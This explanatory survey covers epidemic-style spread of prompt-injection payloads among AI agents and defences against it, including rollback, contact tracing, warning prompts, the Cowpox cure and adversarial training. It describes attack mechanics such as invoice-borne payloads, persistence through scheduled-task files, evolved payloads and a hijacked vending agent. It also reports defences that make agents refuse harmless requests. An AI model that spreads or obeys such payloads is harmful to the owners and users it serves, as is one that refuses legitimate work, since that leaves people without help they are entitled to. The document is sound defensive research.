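Replacing a compromised agent with a copy of another works when the agents are interchangeable, for example when they all answer the same question. In the invoice example, it would replace the mail agent with a second payment agent, and no agent would read the mail. If the least suspicious agent had a hidden payload in its memory, its copy would have it too.

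According to *PropGuard*, cutting links also blocks useful information. Its system instead repairs the agent where the trouble began and then reruns the later work. In the paper's tests on a chain of agents, averaged over five sets of attacks, 38% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 21% with G-Safeguard, which cuts links, 20% with INFA-GUARD and 10% with PropGuard. These systems also differ in how they detect attacks, so the numbers do not isolate the effect of the remedy. INFA-GUARD had a clearer lead over G-Safeguard in its own developers' tests, which is a reason to expect PropGuard's lead to shrink in other people's tests too.

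### Unfinished work and messages already sent

A paused agent usually leaves a task half done. The RogueHandoff-20 tests showed that handing its full record to a successor is dangerous, especially if the record ends with a harmful action ready to run. The owner should delete any pending action and give the successor the original request and any results that someone has checked. Wu and colleagues also want the successor to obtain fresh authorisation for anything that changes files, money or permissions, since the predecessor may have planned actions that nobody approved.

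The messaging system can withdraw a compromised agent's unopened messages. If another agent has already read one, the owner has to treat that agent as exposed and check its memory and files for copies. Messages to people or other companies can't be recalled, so the owner can only warn the recipients.

The compromised agent may also have disclosed passwords or keys, which the owner must replace even if the agent is now clean. *Agents of Chaos (2026)*, a review of attacks on AI agents, lists replacing these credentials as an area that needs more research, along with warning those affected downstream and withdrawing files the agent produced.

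### Why restarting is not enough

Restarting an agent clears its conversation but not its files, so a payload in the start-up file loads again. If the payload was dormant, the restart activates it.

Zha and Wang studied this problem in three open-source agent programs, which they do not name because the developers were still fixing them. They found 31 files or similar stores whose contents could enter a model's prompt. The most dangerous were lists of scheduled tasks, which the software reads at regular intervals. After the attacker sent one message, the payload passed along chains of three agents without human action, including a chain that crossed between programs. Each agent wrote the payload into its own files, read it at the next scheduled check and sent it on.

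They describe the danger as a sequence:

tainted write → exposed read → high-risk action

A *tainted write* saves text that an attacker may have influenced to a lasting file. An *exposed read* loads that text into the model's context. A *high-risk action* is one that could spread the payload or help it persist, such as messaging another agent or changing a start-up file. These three steps can be days apart, so a filter that checks each step separately may miss the connection.

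### Stopping the payload from coming back

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, breaks the sequence at a different point for each kind of file:

- **Start-up files that define the agent's role.** The agent cannot change them at all. Only an administrator can, through a separate channel.
- **Ordinary working files.** The agent may write to them freely, but the software labels a file as tainted if the text could come from an attacker. An agent with full powers cannot then read the file. A simple program can still check it, provided it returns only a limited result, such as "valid" or an error code.
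- **Long-term memory.** New entries go into a waiting area that the agent does not load. An entry moves into trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source and scope, little authority and an expiry date. An instruction such as "always forward invoices" would fail the format check.
- **Outside content.** An agent has to read emails and web pages, so the software lets it read them and then reduces its powers. It can still summarise or classify, but it needs approval for high-risk actions until someone resets its context or an outside check clears it.

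The rule for outside content resembles the behaviour of the exposed foragers, which kept their distance before anyone could know whether they would fall ill. The rule needs no detector, because the software restricts every agent that has read untrusted text, whether or not the text contained an attack.

In tests on one of the three programs, RTW-A blocked all the attacks that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They also prove that the full sequence cannot occur if four conditions hold: the software controls every exposed read and high-risk action, it never loses a label, it starts from clean files, and the model cannot clear its own labels. The proof assumes that the software refuses high-risk actions after exposure. If a person or another program can approve those actions instead, the guarantee depends on how reliably the approver rejects harmful ones.

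Zha and Wang say that legitimate work continued without disruption, but they give no figures. This is doubtful because the mail agent reads outside emails all day, so under RTW-A it would need approval for almost every message to a colleague. A company could reduce the number of approvals by letting the mail agent pass on only fixed fields, such as a supplier number and an amount, which ordinary software can check.

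### Rolling back to a clean state

RTW-A keeps a payload from returning, but an agent that is already compromised still needs cleaning. Its owner can delete the harmful entries from its memory or restore a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent saved before the compromise.

Deleting entries preserves more of the agent's experience, but it often fails. *MemSecBench (2026)* poisoned agents' memories and then tried to repair them. The repair removed the poisoned memories and kept the harmless ones in 56.1% of cases. Most failed repairs lost harmless memories rather than leaving poisoned ones behind.

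*memorywire (2026)* reports a test with 30 false or harmful entries, which gives each method of cleaning the score

score = 2ER × UR / (ER + UR) × RR

ER is the share of harmful entries removed, UR is the share of useful memory kept, and RR measures how well the store resists the return of harmful entries. A method that removes 90% of the harmful entries, keeps 60% of the useful memory and lets no harmful entries return scores 0.72. The score is zero for wiping the whole memory, which makes UR zero, and for doing nothing, which makes ER zero.

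A tool that scanned the entries for suspicious content scored 0.036, because plausible false statements contain nothing that looks like an attack. Tracking where each entry came from and being able to roll it back worked much better. Neither could handle a harmful instruction inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. No automatic method removed such instructions without also destroying the true part, so *memorywire* sets these entries aside for human review.

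Restoring memory from a checkpoint avoids having to judge each entry, but the checkpoint has to date from before the first exposure, not just before the alarm. The rollback must also cover everything derived from the bad material, which in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents (2026)* includes summaries of the original memory. Snapshots that sub-agents inherit from a parent must be rolled back too.

Restoring only part of an agent's state can create new dangers. *Safe to Resume? (2026)* demonstrates this with a coding agent that removes malicious code from a project, checks the result and records that the project is clean. The attacker then causes an error that triggers a rollback. The rollback restores the malicious version of the project but leaves the record unchanged, because the checkpoint covers only the project's files. The agent could then release the malicious version as verified.

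A rollback also cannot undo events outside the system. Suppose an agent pays a supplier at 10:05 and the owner then restores it to its state at 10:00. The agent has no memory of the payment and may send it again. The bank may not recognise the duplicate, because a language model tends to word its second request slightly differently. *Always-On Agents (2026)* warns of repeated payments and of rollbacks that bring back permissions the owner had revoked. It recommends a separate record of irreversible actions, so that a restored agent receives the old result instead of repeating the action. Only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offer any form of rollback.

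### Tracing contacts in both directions

To choose the right checkpoint, the owner needs to know when the compromise began and which agents it reached. The owner can trace backwards from a compromised agent to look for the source, and forwards to look for every agent that read what it wrote.

*PropGuard* does both with a graph in which each point is one agent in one round of work. A point contains the agent's reply, the messages it received, its memory and the results of its tools. Arrows lead to the same agent's next round and to every agent that used its messages. The system then works in four steps:

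1. A fast detector picks out the most suspicious points from the replies alone.
2. A trained model starts from these points and explores their neighbours, using the full records, until it has a suspicious part of the graph.
3. The system judges whether each point in this part is harmful, and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
4. Harmful points with no harmful point leading into them count as sources. The system repairs the sources, then reruns the affected later work in order.

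Tracing backwards is particularly valuable when a few agents cause most of the spread. In the earlier example, one compromised agent in ten compromises 20 others and the rest compromise nobody. Tracing forwards from a compromised agent finds two further cases on average, while tracing backwards from any agent except the first case leads to a superspreader and then to its 19 other victims.

The method depends on complete records. If an agent picks up the payload from a web page or shared folder that the system does not log, the agent will look like a source, and the real source will stay in place. Rerunning the work could then compromise the same agent again.

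### A worked case with ten agents

Suppose ten agents work for one company. Agent 1 reads outside mail, agent 4 hands out work and agent 10 makes payments. The software that runs them logs every message and file access, and saves a checkpoint every hour.

At 9:05, agent 1 opens an invoice that contains a payload. It copies the payload into its task list and sends it to agent 4, which adopts it and writes it into a shared plan. Agents 5, 6 and 7 read the plan, but only agent 6 follows the payload. At 9:30, agent 6 asks agent 10 to pay an unknown account. Agent 10 tries, but an allowlist blocks the payment and raises an alarm.

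1. **Stop.** The software pauses agents 6 and 10, cancels the payment and saves both agents' files and logs.
2. **Trace backwards.** The log leads from agent 6 to the shared plan, then to agent 4, agent 1 and the invoice. The software pauses agents 1 and 4.
3. **Trace forwards.** The software lists everyone who has read anything that agents 1, 4 and 6 wrote since 9:05. Only agents 5, 7 and 10 appear on the list. Agents 5 and 7 lose their permission to send messages or change shared files until someone has checked them. Agents 2, 3, 8 and 9 keep working.
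4. **Remove the copies.** The owner locks away the invoice and the shared plan, withdraws unread messages and replaces every password that agents 1, 4 and 6 could see.
5. **Restore.** Agents 1, 4 and 6 return to the 9:00 checkpoint, including their task lists and start-up files. The owner checks the memories of agents 5, 7 and 10. Agent 10 had tried to make the payment, so it returns to the checkpoint as well.
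6. **Reconcile.** Agent 10 had paid a genuine supplier at 9:10. The owner adds this payment to its restored record so that it will not pay twice.
7. **Resume.** Agent 4 writes a new plan from the original requests. The agents regain their permissions in stages, with agent 10's permission to pay coming last.

If the owner had restarted only agent 6, it might have reread the shared plan and been compromised again. Restoring all ten agents would have been simpler, but four of them would have needlessly lost half an hour of good work.

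This example assumes favorable timing. Agent 4 was compromised before the alarm, and a faster payload could have reached more agents by 9:30. The log and the checkpoints let the owner repair the damage, but the allowlist prevented the loss of money.

### Who may isolate someone else's agent

*PropGuard* and INFA-GUARD both assume a defender that can read and change every agent. When agents belong to different owners, no single party can do this. An agent's owner can pause and clean it. Other owners can only refuse its messages. The platform's operator can suspend its account, withdraw its undelivered messages and revoke its signing key, so that other participants' software rejects its messages. But the operator cannot look inside the agent or remove the payload.

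It would therefore make sense to let the operator isolate an agent and leave restoration to the owner. The operator could suspend an agent at once for a short period, but would need stronger evidence to extend the suspension. Before the agent could reconnect, its owner would have to show what it had restored and from which date. Contracts could settle these powers before an incident, when nobody yet knows whose agent will be compromised first.

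Accusations from other agents are poor evidence that an agent is compromised, since attackers on Microsoft's test network turned dozens of agents against a healthy one. A signed message that contains the payload is better evidence, because it shows which agent's software sent it. But a healthy agent that forwards a payload as a warning also signs it. To avoid suspending agents that report attacks, an operator needs to check whether the sender followed the payload's instructions or urged others to follow them.

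Owners also need a way to appeal, because isolating a healthy agent does harm. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that users, operators and auditors should be able to challenge an agent's state and reopen a recovery, even after an internal repair has reported success. This would protect owners from mistaken suspensions and other members from owners who declare their agents clean too soon.

An attacker who hijacked an automated security agent could use it to disconnect healthy members. The operator can limit this risk by capping how many agents the security agent may suspend at once and by having suspensions expire unless a person confirms them. But the cap could slow the response to a real outbreak, so a person should be able to raise it quickly.

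A company can protect its own agents without waiting for the operator to decide or asking anyone's permission. It can stop them from reading a suspect's messages and move payments to an agent with no outside contacts. These measures protect only the company's own agents. Nurse ants did something similar in the experiment by Stroeymeyt and colleagues, where they moved the brood deeper into the nest without expelling the exposed foragers.

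## Making the healthy agents resistant

Cleaning a compromised agent does not stop the same payload from working on that agent again or on the next one that reads it. A population is therefore safer if its healthy members also become harder to compromise. Some ants gain resistance to a fungus by catching a little of it from a nestmate.

### Small doses among ants

*Lasius neglectus* ants that have spent five days with a fungus-exposed nestmate are more likely to survive a later high dose of the same fungus. In *Social Transfer of Pathogenic Fungus Promotes Active Immunisation in Ant Colonies*, Konrad, Vyleta and colleagues (2012) investigated why. They put spores on one worker, using a dose that kills about half of ants kept alone, and housed it with five untreated workers. In control groups, the treated worker received the same liquid without spores.

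After three days and after five, body tissue from the exposed ants' nestmates slowed the fungus more than tissue from the control groups (p = 0.002). These nestmates had mild infections. When the researchers sterilised the nestmates' surfaces and examined their insides, they found live fungus in 9 of 14 on each day. The infected nestmates carried about a tenth as much fungus as directly exposed ants, and in a separate test only 3 of 150 nestmates died of it. The nestmates probably picked up the spores while grooming the exposed ant.

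Konrad and colleagues then gave isolated ants a dose low enough to kill only 2%. This alone raised their antifungal activity (p = 0.046), whereas the dose that kills half lowered it. In two more experiments, they kept spores from passing between ants. In one, a fine mesh let through only sights and airborne smells. In the other, new nestmates joined the exposed ant after two days, when its spores no longer rubbed off. The nestmates did not become more resistant in either experiment, so they seem to respond to the fungus itself and not to an alarm or protective substances from the exposed ant.

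The resistance is narrow, since the nestmates' tissue was no better than usual at stopping a bacterium. Acquiring it is also risky. *Immunity in Society* notes that the spores do not appear to be weakened and compares the process to variolation, the deliberate infection of people with a small dose of a live pathogen. In Konrad and colleagues' model of a colony, passing on small doses ended outbreaks faster and with fewer deaths than passing on protective substances, unless even a tiny dose could kill.

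Since a payload usually has no harmless dose, designers have to produce resistance in other ways.

### How many agents must be immune

When enough members of a colony are immune, they also protect the others. *The Mechanisms of Social Immunity Against Fungal Infections in Eusocial Insects* calls this herd immunity. The share needed follows from the reproduction number. If a share v of agents is immune and all agents mix evenly, a compromised agent wastes that share of its contacts, and R falls to R(1 − v). This is below 1 when

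v > 1 − 1/R

If R is 4, more than 75% of agents must be immune. If R is 1.7, the average early value in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 41% would be enough.

Protection is rarely perfect. If it blocks a share e of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, R falls to R(1 − ev), and the condition becomes

v > (1 − 1/R)/e

With R = 4 and e = 0.9, the owner has to protect 83% of the agents. With e = 0.7, the formula gives 107%, so protecting every agent would not be enough.

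This formula assumes that the protection fails independently on each agent. Among copies of one model, failures are likely to be correlated. A defence that blocks 90% of attacks may stop nine out of ten payloads on every agent but fail to stop the tenth on any of them. For that tenth payload, R is still 4, and attackers will search for it. Testers should therefore estimate e from the most successful payload they can find, not from an average over many.

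### A paragraph of warning

The simplest protection is a short written warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the end of each fresh agent's start-up file, explaining that some agents carry self-spreading goals and that a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent is a sign of this. The paragraph instructs the agent to refuse such requests and help stop the spread. The researchers used the first version they generated, without tuning it.

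Without the warning, carriers of the four action payloads converted about half of the fresh agents they met. With it, the payloads stopped spreading.

The researchers then tried to evolve payloads that would get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrote the payloads could read full transcripts of earlier attempts. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop. The best one converted a first agent about 5% of the time. It was written as a practical tip about keeping notes, with only a gentle suggestion to tell others. In a few other cases, an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the payload on.

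This result is encouraging because the warning targets something these payloads need, which is a clear request to be passed on. When the request is only implied, later carriers stop mentioning it and the payload tends to stop spreading.

In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to clean its own start-up file. A warning can therefore both lower the chance of adoption and speed up recovery, though the paper does not report how often carriers recovered.

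The search for a way past the warning covered only one model and one method of writing payloads. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, might defeat the warning. The experiments also used short conversations, so it is unclear how well the warning works after an agent has accumulated files for weeks. The warning is in the agent's start-up file, so an agent that agrees to replace that file also deletes the warning. Owners should put the warning where the agent cannot edit it.

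The warning would probably do little against the kind of cheating Vaid studied, where agents copied a bad example that nobody had asked them to spread. It might also make agents refuse legitimate requests to pass something on. False-memory vaccines, which plant a memory of having resisted an attack, can similarly make agents less cooperative.

### A cure that spreads like the attack

*Cowpox*, by Wu and colleagues, is a defence for an owner who controls only a few agents and cannot put a warning in all the others. It works against the attack in *Agent Smith*, where each agent keeps an album of images and its retrieval software picks the one that best fits the recent conversation. The attacker alters an image so that the software keeps picking it and the model responds to it with harmful text. That text enters the conversation and makes the software more likely to pick the image again.

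Cowpox breaks this loop in four steps:

1. A guarded agent receives an image during an ordinary conversation and answers a question about it. A language model checks whether the answer is harmful.
2. If it is, the guarded agent makes a cure. It alters either the harmful image or a harmless one until the retrieval software ranks the result above the harmful image in conversations that contain the harmful text. The cure itself leads to normal answers.
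3. The guarded agent replaces the harmful image in its album with the cure.
4. Other agents receive the cure in conversation. Their software now picks it instead of the harmful image, so they stop spreading the attack and spread the cure.

Let ε be the probability that an agent with the cure converts a compromised partner when it asks the questions, and η the probability that a compromised agent converts a cured partner. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack eventually disappears if ε > η, assuming that agents do not lose the images from memory. The reason is easiest to see once every agent has one image or the other. The compromised share r then changes by

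dr/dt = −(ε − η)r(1 − r)/2

which is negative whenever ε is larger. With ε = 0.6, η = 0.2 and half of the agents compromised, the share falls by five percentage points per round.

The researchers tested this with 128 agents, of which only four were guarded. The table shows the share of agents compromised in one of the attacks.

| Round | Without Cowpox | With Cowpox |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63% | 27% |
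| 32 | 91% | 63% |
| 50 | 99% | 2% |

Cowpox ended the outbreak but prevented few compromises. The share of agents compromised at the same time peaked at 76%, and by round 32 the attack had compromised 91% of the agents at least once. That may be acceptable if a compromised agent only says something offensive, but not if it can make payments. Adding guarded agents lowered the peak, to about 40% with 16 of them.

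The checking model does not have to be very accurate, because a guarded agent usually sees the harmful image several times and has several chances to catch it. When asked once, the model judged 85% of answers correctly.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who obtained the cure and altered it until it beat the original cure and caused harm again. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. The researchers argue that cures are always easier to find than attacks, because a cure only has to win the retrieval contest, while a harmful image must also cause harm. But the attacker moves first each time, and the new image can spread until a guarded agent encounters it.

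### Whether the cure makes agents alike

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their cure can make conversations monotonous, because agents keep picking the same one or two images. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) make this their main objection in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, arguing that such a cure suppresses the attack without restoring the agents to normal.

Over 64 rounds, the variety of images that agents picked under Cowpox was 41 to 60% of the level in an unattacked population, compared with 27 to 29% with no defence. But the variety of what the agents said stayed close to normal under Cowpox, although the topics shifted. The objection is therefore well supported for the choice of images and less so for the conversations. It would matter more for agents that look up customer records, because picking the same record every time would be a serious fault.

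Ma and colleagues propose that each agent check itself by rehearsing conversations. The agent privately plays four invented characters, who talk in pairs about images from its album. Different characters should pick different images. If a harmful image is present, the software tends to pick it for all of them. The variety is measured by entropy,

E = −Σ P log₂ P

where P is the share of rehearsals in which a given image comes up. If four rehearsals produce four different images, E is 2 bits, and if they all produce the same image, E is 0. The system also compares the meanings of the conversations, and treats the agent as compromised only if both measures are unusually low.

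To clean an agent, the system first checks whether the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply. If so, it deletes the newest image and the latest exchange. Otherwise it splits the album in half and repeats the rehearsal with each half. It keeps splitting any half that looks suspicious until three or fewer images remain, then deletes those.

Across eight versions of the attack, at most 7 of 128 agents were ever compromised, and in most versions none were. In Ma and colleagues' own runs of Cowpox, the attack compromised nearly every agent at some point in most tests. But the comparison favours the new method, because it runs on every agent, while Cowpox is meant for owners who can guard only a few. The results for other models also need checking, because two of the models have identical figures to the last digit, both without a defence and with Cowpox, which suggests a copying error.

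The rehearsals wrongly flagged about 6 to 7% of healthy agents. If 5% of a population were compromised and the method found 95% of those agents, more than half of the flagged agents would be healthy. A wrongly flagged agent loses part of its memory but stays in the population. In a separate test, the cleaning removed 98% of harmful images and kept 81% of harmless ones. The rehearsals also doubled the running time.

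### Resistance trained into the model

A developer can build resistance into the model itself, where no payload can delete it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked. The defenders earned one for resisting the injection and still completing their task, so they could not succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

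In a replica of an earlier contest for human attackers, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. It also took over a working vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and used it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

After the training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Attacks with forged reasoning, like those Ye and colleagues studied, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability.

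These figures come from attacks on single agents and do not measure whether a compromised agent passes anything on. If 0.05% were the chance of a complete hop from one agent to the next, a compromised agent would need 2,000 contacts to reach R = 1. At 10%, it would need ten, so the number of contacts required depends heavily on which attack is used.

The lowest figure also comes from direct injections by the same attacker that supplied the training examples. Indirect injections matter more in a population, and OpenAI says that the model scores above 97% on several tests of them, so it could still fail up to 3% of the time. Other attackers may succeed more often. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a payload developed over thousands of trials reached 60 to 80% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a model of the same generation, though OpenAI's post doesn't include figures for Luna.

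Training resembles the ants' small doses because the model learns from real attacks, but a developer can do it offline, where a failure harms nobody. However, retraining a model may take months, while an owner can add a warning to a start-up file within minutes of seeing a new payload.

Training can make a model resistant without exercises against an attacker like GPT-Red. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved as if it always had the warning in its system prompt and refused even harmless payloads that included a request to copy them.

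### Mixing models

If a payload works on only one model, agents running on other models are immune to it. Suppose R would be 4 in a population that ran entirely on the vulnerable model. With m models in equal shares and even mixing, R falls to 4/m, so five models would be enough to stop an outbreak.

A payload may work on several models. An image in *Agent Smith* defeated two models at once, and the action payloads in *Mind Viruses* spread well on GPT-5.4 even though the researchers had developed them against Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company. Preparing for several models also need not be expensive. The searches in *Share-Borne AI Virus* cost about $2 to $200 per model in fees.

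Models from different developers may share some weaknesses. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that the same themes recurred in their evolved payloads, such as survival after a loss of memory, official protocols and "resonance". Nearly every model they tested produced these themes when asked to write a self-spreading text. Removing the themes made the ideological payloads, especially the harmful ones, spread less well on Gemini 3 Flash. This is a reason not to treat different models as fully independent, though it does not prove that all models respond to the themes. The researchers expect ideologies to survive less well in a mixed population but did not test one.

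An owner can get more protection by choosing which agents run on the most resistant model. The agent that reads outside mail connects the team to attackers, and the agent that hands out work connects the other agents to each other. If both run on the most resistant model, a payload has to get past that model before it can reach most of the team. The herd immunity formula understates this benefit because it assumes immune agents are scattered at random.

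### A proposed immune system for agents

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, combine many of these ideas in one design. Its six layers run from secure hardware that proves an agent's identity, through sandboxes and rule checks, to a network in which agents share protections. The paper calls these protections vaccines. Some are rules or prompts, like the warning paragraph. Others change the model's internal activity. For example, a *steering vector* s is a list of numbers that the software adds to the activity h at one layer of the model:

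h ← h + αs

The number α sets the strength of the push, and s comes from comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts.

In the design, an agent that notices something suspicious proposes several vaccines. A simulator tests each one on a collection of normal actions and rejects any that blocks more than a set share of those actions, typically 1 to 5%. The agent installs the vaccines that pass and sends them to its peers.

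None of this is a measured result. Shen and colleagues say they have not yet run large-scale experiments on false positives, speed of response or how soon attackers get around a vaccine. Experiments elsewhere support some parts of this, such as warnings in prompts and cures that spread between agents, but they do not show that agents can write safe vaccines for one another during an outbreak.

The paper's epidemic model needs repair as well. It divides agents into susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated, with one equation for each group. Adding the four equations should give zero, because vaccination does not change the number of agents. Instead the total changes by

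ηH − ωV

where ηH is the rate at which the system produces new vaccinations and ωV is the rate at which they wear off. Newly vaccinated agents appear from nowhere, and agents whose vaccine wears off vanish. Moving both terms through the susceptible group would fix this, but as written the equations cannot predict the size of an outbreak.

### Keeping attacks out of the cure

A channel that can deliver a cure to every agent can also deliver an attack to them. Cowpox does not check who made an image. Its cure and the attack both spread because ordinary agents accept whatever their retrieval software ranks highest.

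Cures in text form are harder still to tell from attacks. A message that asks an agent to copy some protection into its start-up file and tell others to do the same has the same form as a payload. One payload in *Mind Viruses* was even presented as a survival kit. An agent that follows the warning paragraph has to refuse such a message even when the cure is genuine, and it is right to do so. The owner should install text protections directly, through the separate administrator's channel that Zha and Wang recommend for start-up files, so that agents never have to accept one from a peer. Cleaned agents need the same protection. One cleaned carrier in *Mind Viruses* told its future self to consult other agents when in doubt, which an attacker could exploit.

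Shen and colleagues propose that the sender sign each vaccine with a key tied to the sender's hardware and give it an expiry date. Receivers would check the signature before loading the vaccine. As with signed messages, this keeps out impostors but not a hijacked agent with a valid key, and Shen and colleagues warn that compromised peers could distribute malicious vaccines. The signing key should therefore belong to a service that reads no outside content, and a person should approve each release.

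Vaccines would also be safer if they could only block actions, and never give instructions or grant permissions. A malicious one could then disrupt work but not direct it. Even so, the simulator's test would miss some dangerous vaccines. If security alerts make up 0.1% of an agent's normal actions, a vaccine that blocks every alert is far below the 1% limit. The test needs a separate list of actions that no vaccine may block.

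An owner can try a vaccine on a few agents before giving it to the rest, but the compromise keeps spreading in the meantime. In the earlier example where the compromised share doubles every 2.3 rounds, it would grow about eightfold over a seven-round trial. Pausing the most connected agents during the trial would slow this growth.

Companies may be safer sharing samples of payloads with each other than sharing finished cures. In Konrad and colleagues' experiments, the ants passed on the fungus and each nestmate built up its own resistance, so there was no cure for a parasite to imitate. A company that receives a sample can likewise develop its own filter or warning and test it on its own normal traffic, in case the sample is a trick to make it block harmless messages. The company has to keep the sample away from its working agents, since reading it could compromise them, but it can have the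 sample read by a copy of the agent that has no permissions and no contacts.

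## What collective defence costs

Every defence against compromised agents also burdens healthy ones, and false alarms account for much of that burden when compromises are rare. Suppose an owner checks 1,000 agents, of which five are compromised. The detector catches 95% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. On average, it flags 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 compromised agents and 0.02 × 995 = 19.9 healthy ones, so about 20 of the roughly 25 agents the owner isolates would be healthy.

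Repeated checks make this worse. If the owner runs the detector every day and each day's errors are independent, a healthy agent has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days.

### When isolation is worth it

Let q be the probability that an agent is compromised, C the cost of isolating a healthy agent, and L the loss from leaving a compromised one connected. Isolating the agent costs (1 − q)C on average, and leaving it alone costs qL. The owner should therefore isolate when qL > (1 − q)C, which is the same as

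q > C/(C + L)

In the example, a flagged agent is compromised with probability 4.75/24.65, or 19%. Isolating it is worthwhile only if L is more than 4.2 times C.

L grows with the reproduction number, R. If each compromised agent does damage h and R is below 1, leaving one compromised agent connected leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) compromised agents, including the first, so L = h/(1 − R). If h = 2C, the owner should isolate an agent when the probability that it is compromised is above 33% for R = 0, 20% for R = 0.5, and 5% for R = 0.9.

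When R is above 1, L can be the damage of a whole outbreak, but isolating one agent may barely reduce the expected damage. In the earlier example with R = 2, each compromised agent had an 82% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With five such agents, an outbreak is almost certain, and removing one still leaves the chance at 99.9%. Removing the last one lowers it from 82% to zero. The detector in the example finds all five only 77% of the time, so the owner would do better to bring R down first by limiting every agent's messages.

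### The same problem at the hive entrance

The biologist Kern Reeve analysed this trade-off for animals in 1989. A honeybee guard has to decide whether an arriving bee belongs to the colony, but the smells of nestmates and strangers overlap. A stricter guard admits fewer robbers but turns away more nestmates. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) explains that the best threshold depends on how often the guard meets each kind of bee and how much harm each mistake does. When nectar is plentiful and robbing does less harm, honeybees admit more nestmates and more strangers.

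Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited Reeve's theory, but only 45 that derived a hypothesis from it. About 80% of those agreed with the theory and 9% disagreed. This is good support for the general idea, although the review counted results without weighting the studies by size or quality.

The theory implies that the same alarm should be given more weight during an outbreak. If 50 of the 1,000 agents were compromised instead of five, a flagged agent would have a 71% chance of being compromised rather than 19%.

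Scharf and colleagues also suggest that an animal might become stricter after meeting several strangers in a row. Attackers could exploit a detector that adapts this way by using a burst of crude attacks to make it strict enough to flag many healthy agents. In a cautionary exception from the review, paper wasps with a parasitic wasp in their nest were expected to become stricter, but they accepted more strangers and also rejected more nestmates. The parasites may have interfered with their hosts' ability to recognise each other.

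### What defence costs insects

Some honeybee workers protect their colony by opening sealed cells and removing dead or diseased brood. Only about 10% of colonies not bred for this behaviour do it reliably, and biologists suspected it was rare because hygienic workers also remove healthy brood. *Honey bee hygienic behaviour does not incur a cost* (Bigio, Al Toufailia and Ratnieks) tested this in ten colonies. The hygienic colonies were no more likely than the others to remove healthy brood, according to the beekeeping magazine Bee Craft (2014). A test of ten colonies could miss a small difference, but the result leaves the rarity of the behaviour unexplained. Insects do make such mistakes when the cue is wrong, as when ants unpacked healthy pupae that carried the smell of infected ones.

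Removing sick brood can also deprive a colony of workers, because some of the brood might have survived. *Phenotypic and Genetic Analyses of the Varroa Sensitive Hygienic Trait* proposes that bees tolerate the parasitic mite *Varroa* until it does more harm than the loss of the young bees would. A colony that did this would be applying the isolation rule. In support, the paper reports that workers removed a larger share of brood when more of it was infested, but this would also happen if they responded in proportion to the infestation, with no threshold.

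Defence can also use up an insect's own resources. Honeybees spread an antiseptic enzyme, glucose oxidase, through the hive. In *Social immunity in honeybees*, Jones, Shipley and Arnold (2018) found that caged bees kept at low density had more enzyme activity and weighed less than those kept at high density. They interpret this as a trade-off, though low density may have affected enzyme activity and weight separately. Neither this result nor the brood counts measure how much labour a colony diverts from other work.

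The evidence is mixed on whether collective defence weakens individual defence. Burying beetles make antimicrobial enzymes that they can use either to protect themselves or to clean the carcass on which they raise their young, so using more for one leaves less for the other. *Pathogen-specific social immunity is associated with erosion of individual immune function* reports a similar pattern in an ant, but *No Genetic Tradeoffs between Hygienic Behaviour and Individual Innate Immunity* found none in honeybees. The beetles face a tradeoff because both defences draw on one supply, and agents would too if an owner paid for a shared monitor out of the budget for making each agent resistant.

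### Warnings that make agents refuse their colleagues

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski et al., 2025) measured how a defence affects cooperation among agents. It simulated a chemistry laboratory where seven agents worked to improve the crystals of a porous material. One agent managed the project, another operated a robot, and the other five reviewed literature, wrote code, designed equipment, advised on chemistry and analysed data.

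After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one of the five agents a malicious instruction meant to make the robot cause an explosion. They ran each combination of model and defence 36 times, using each of 12 attack texts three times. *Robustness* is the share of runs without an explosion.

The researchers tried four defences:

- **Passive instruction.** The system prompt tells every agent to watch for suspicious messages and keep to its own rules.
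- **Active instruction.** The prompt also tells agents to warn the others.
- **Passive vaccine.** Each agent starts with a false memory of having received a harmful request and ignored it.
- **Active vaccine.** In the false memory, the agent also alerts a colleague.

The instructions were generic, and the false memories described unrelated situations, such as an order to ship the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

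To measure cooperation, the researchers took 30 agents from undisturbed runs, each with a history of seven messages, and gave each six harmless but unusual requests. In the table, the first number is robustness and the second is the share of these requests that agents accepted, both in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
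| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |
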